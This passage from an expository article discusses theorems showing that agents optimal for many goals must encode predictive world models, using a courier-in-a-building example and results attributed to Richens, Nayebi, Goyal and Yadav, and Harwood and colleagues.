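Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it, because the goals are about the true states and there is no deadline. A blind agent can choose a or b and then act at random for ever. It will keep returning to the hall and taking the lift by accident, and each such ride counts, so the agent may achieve its goal without noticing. Only the first decision requires knowledge. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false.

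If the goals are instead about what the agent observes, a blind agent needs no knowledge of the building to be optimal. Nayebi notes that different hidden environments can then produce the same observations, so no procedure can recover the hidden probabilities without further assumptions. Good performance still requires memory. If two histories make a tested prediction come out clearly differently, an agent that treats them alike will lose some of its bets.

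In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume that the environment can restart, so one can recreate a history and question the agent repeatedly from the same point. They show that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a model of how its observations develop. Recreating the agent's situation approximately rather than exactly requires exponentially fewer samples and adds a small, bounded error.

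### Whether the model is inside the agent

Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a model, but explicitly don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan. For example, a courier can answer all the questions about 20 rides by storing only the number 14 and comparing it with k. Anyone who knows the procedure can turn that number into the probability 0.7, but the courier may be unable to use it to predict a ride. Since the agent's internal workings produce its choices, they must contain the information in some form, but the theorem doesn't specify which.

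The result establishes more than Savage's theorem, which attributes probabilities to a coherent agent even if those probabilities are badly wrong. Because the agent is assumed to succeed in the real environment, the recovered probabilities must be close to the true ones.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. In reinforcement learning, a model-free method trains a policy without building an explicit model. The theorem implies that an agent can't be competent at all these goals without the information such a model would contain. It doesn't rule out model-free methods, because a network trained this way could acquire that information implicitly, as the Sokoban network apparently acquired planning.

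The result also depends heavily on the choice of goals. Each question in effect tests whether a probability is above k/N, so an agent that answers correctly unsurprisingly reveals the probability. Harwood, Faustino and Altair say in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) that this class of goals "feels unnatural". An agent could be very good at delivering parcels without knowing how to bet on the number of arrivals in 1,000 rides.

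Nayebi proves that transition probabilities don't, in general, determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, if the courier broke on the stairs during one trip, we couldn't tell from even a perfect transition table whether the lift would have worked on that trip. The probabilities are the same whether one power cut darkens the stairs and stops the lift or the two fail independently.

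### One step, one goal or many goals

Agents that look only one step ahead reveal much less about transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues consider agents that are optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states after the next move", and prove that their policies put no limits on any single transition probability. In the original building, such a courier takes the stairs to be in the office after one move, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01. Its choices still show which action is more likely to succeed, so it must rank its actions for each target, but it doesn't need to know the probabilities.

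Harwood and colleagues measure how much an agent reveals about its environment by pursuing a single Markov reward. They assume that all transition tables are equally likely beforehand and that the reward depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state. Learning the optimal policy then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, although the environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, each with infinitely many possible values.

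This contrast has more to do with using one goal or many than with using rewards or logic. An observer who can vary the rewards can also recover probabilities. Suppose the hall again has a desk that always accepts parcels, now for a reward of c, while delivery to the office earns 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a lift that works half the time, an optimal courier switches from the lift to the desk when c passes 0.909. The observer can calculate from this threshold that the lift works with probability 0.5. Temporal goals also reveal this probability, without a discount factor or a sure alternative, because they can refer to the number of successes.

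A modeller who states goals in logic can therefore leave transition probabilities out of the goals, but an agent still needs to know them to succeed at a wide range of goals. For a narrow task, such as eventually reaching the office, the agent may need to know only which transitions are possible.
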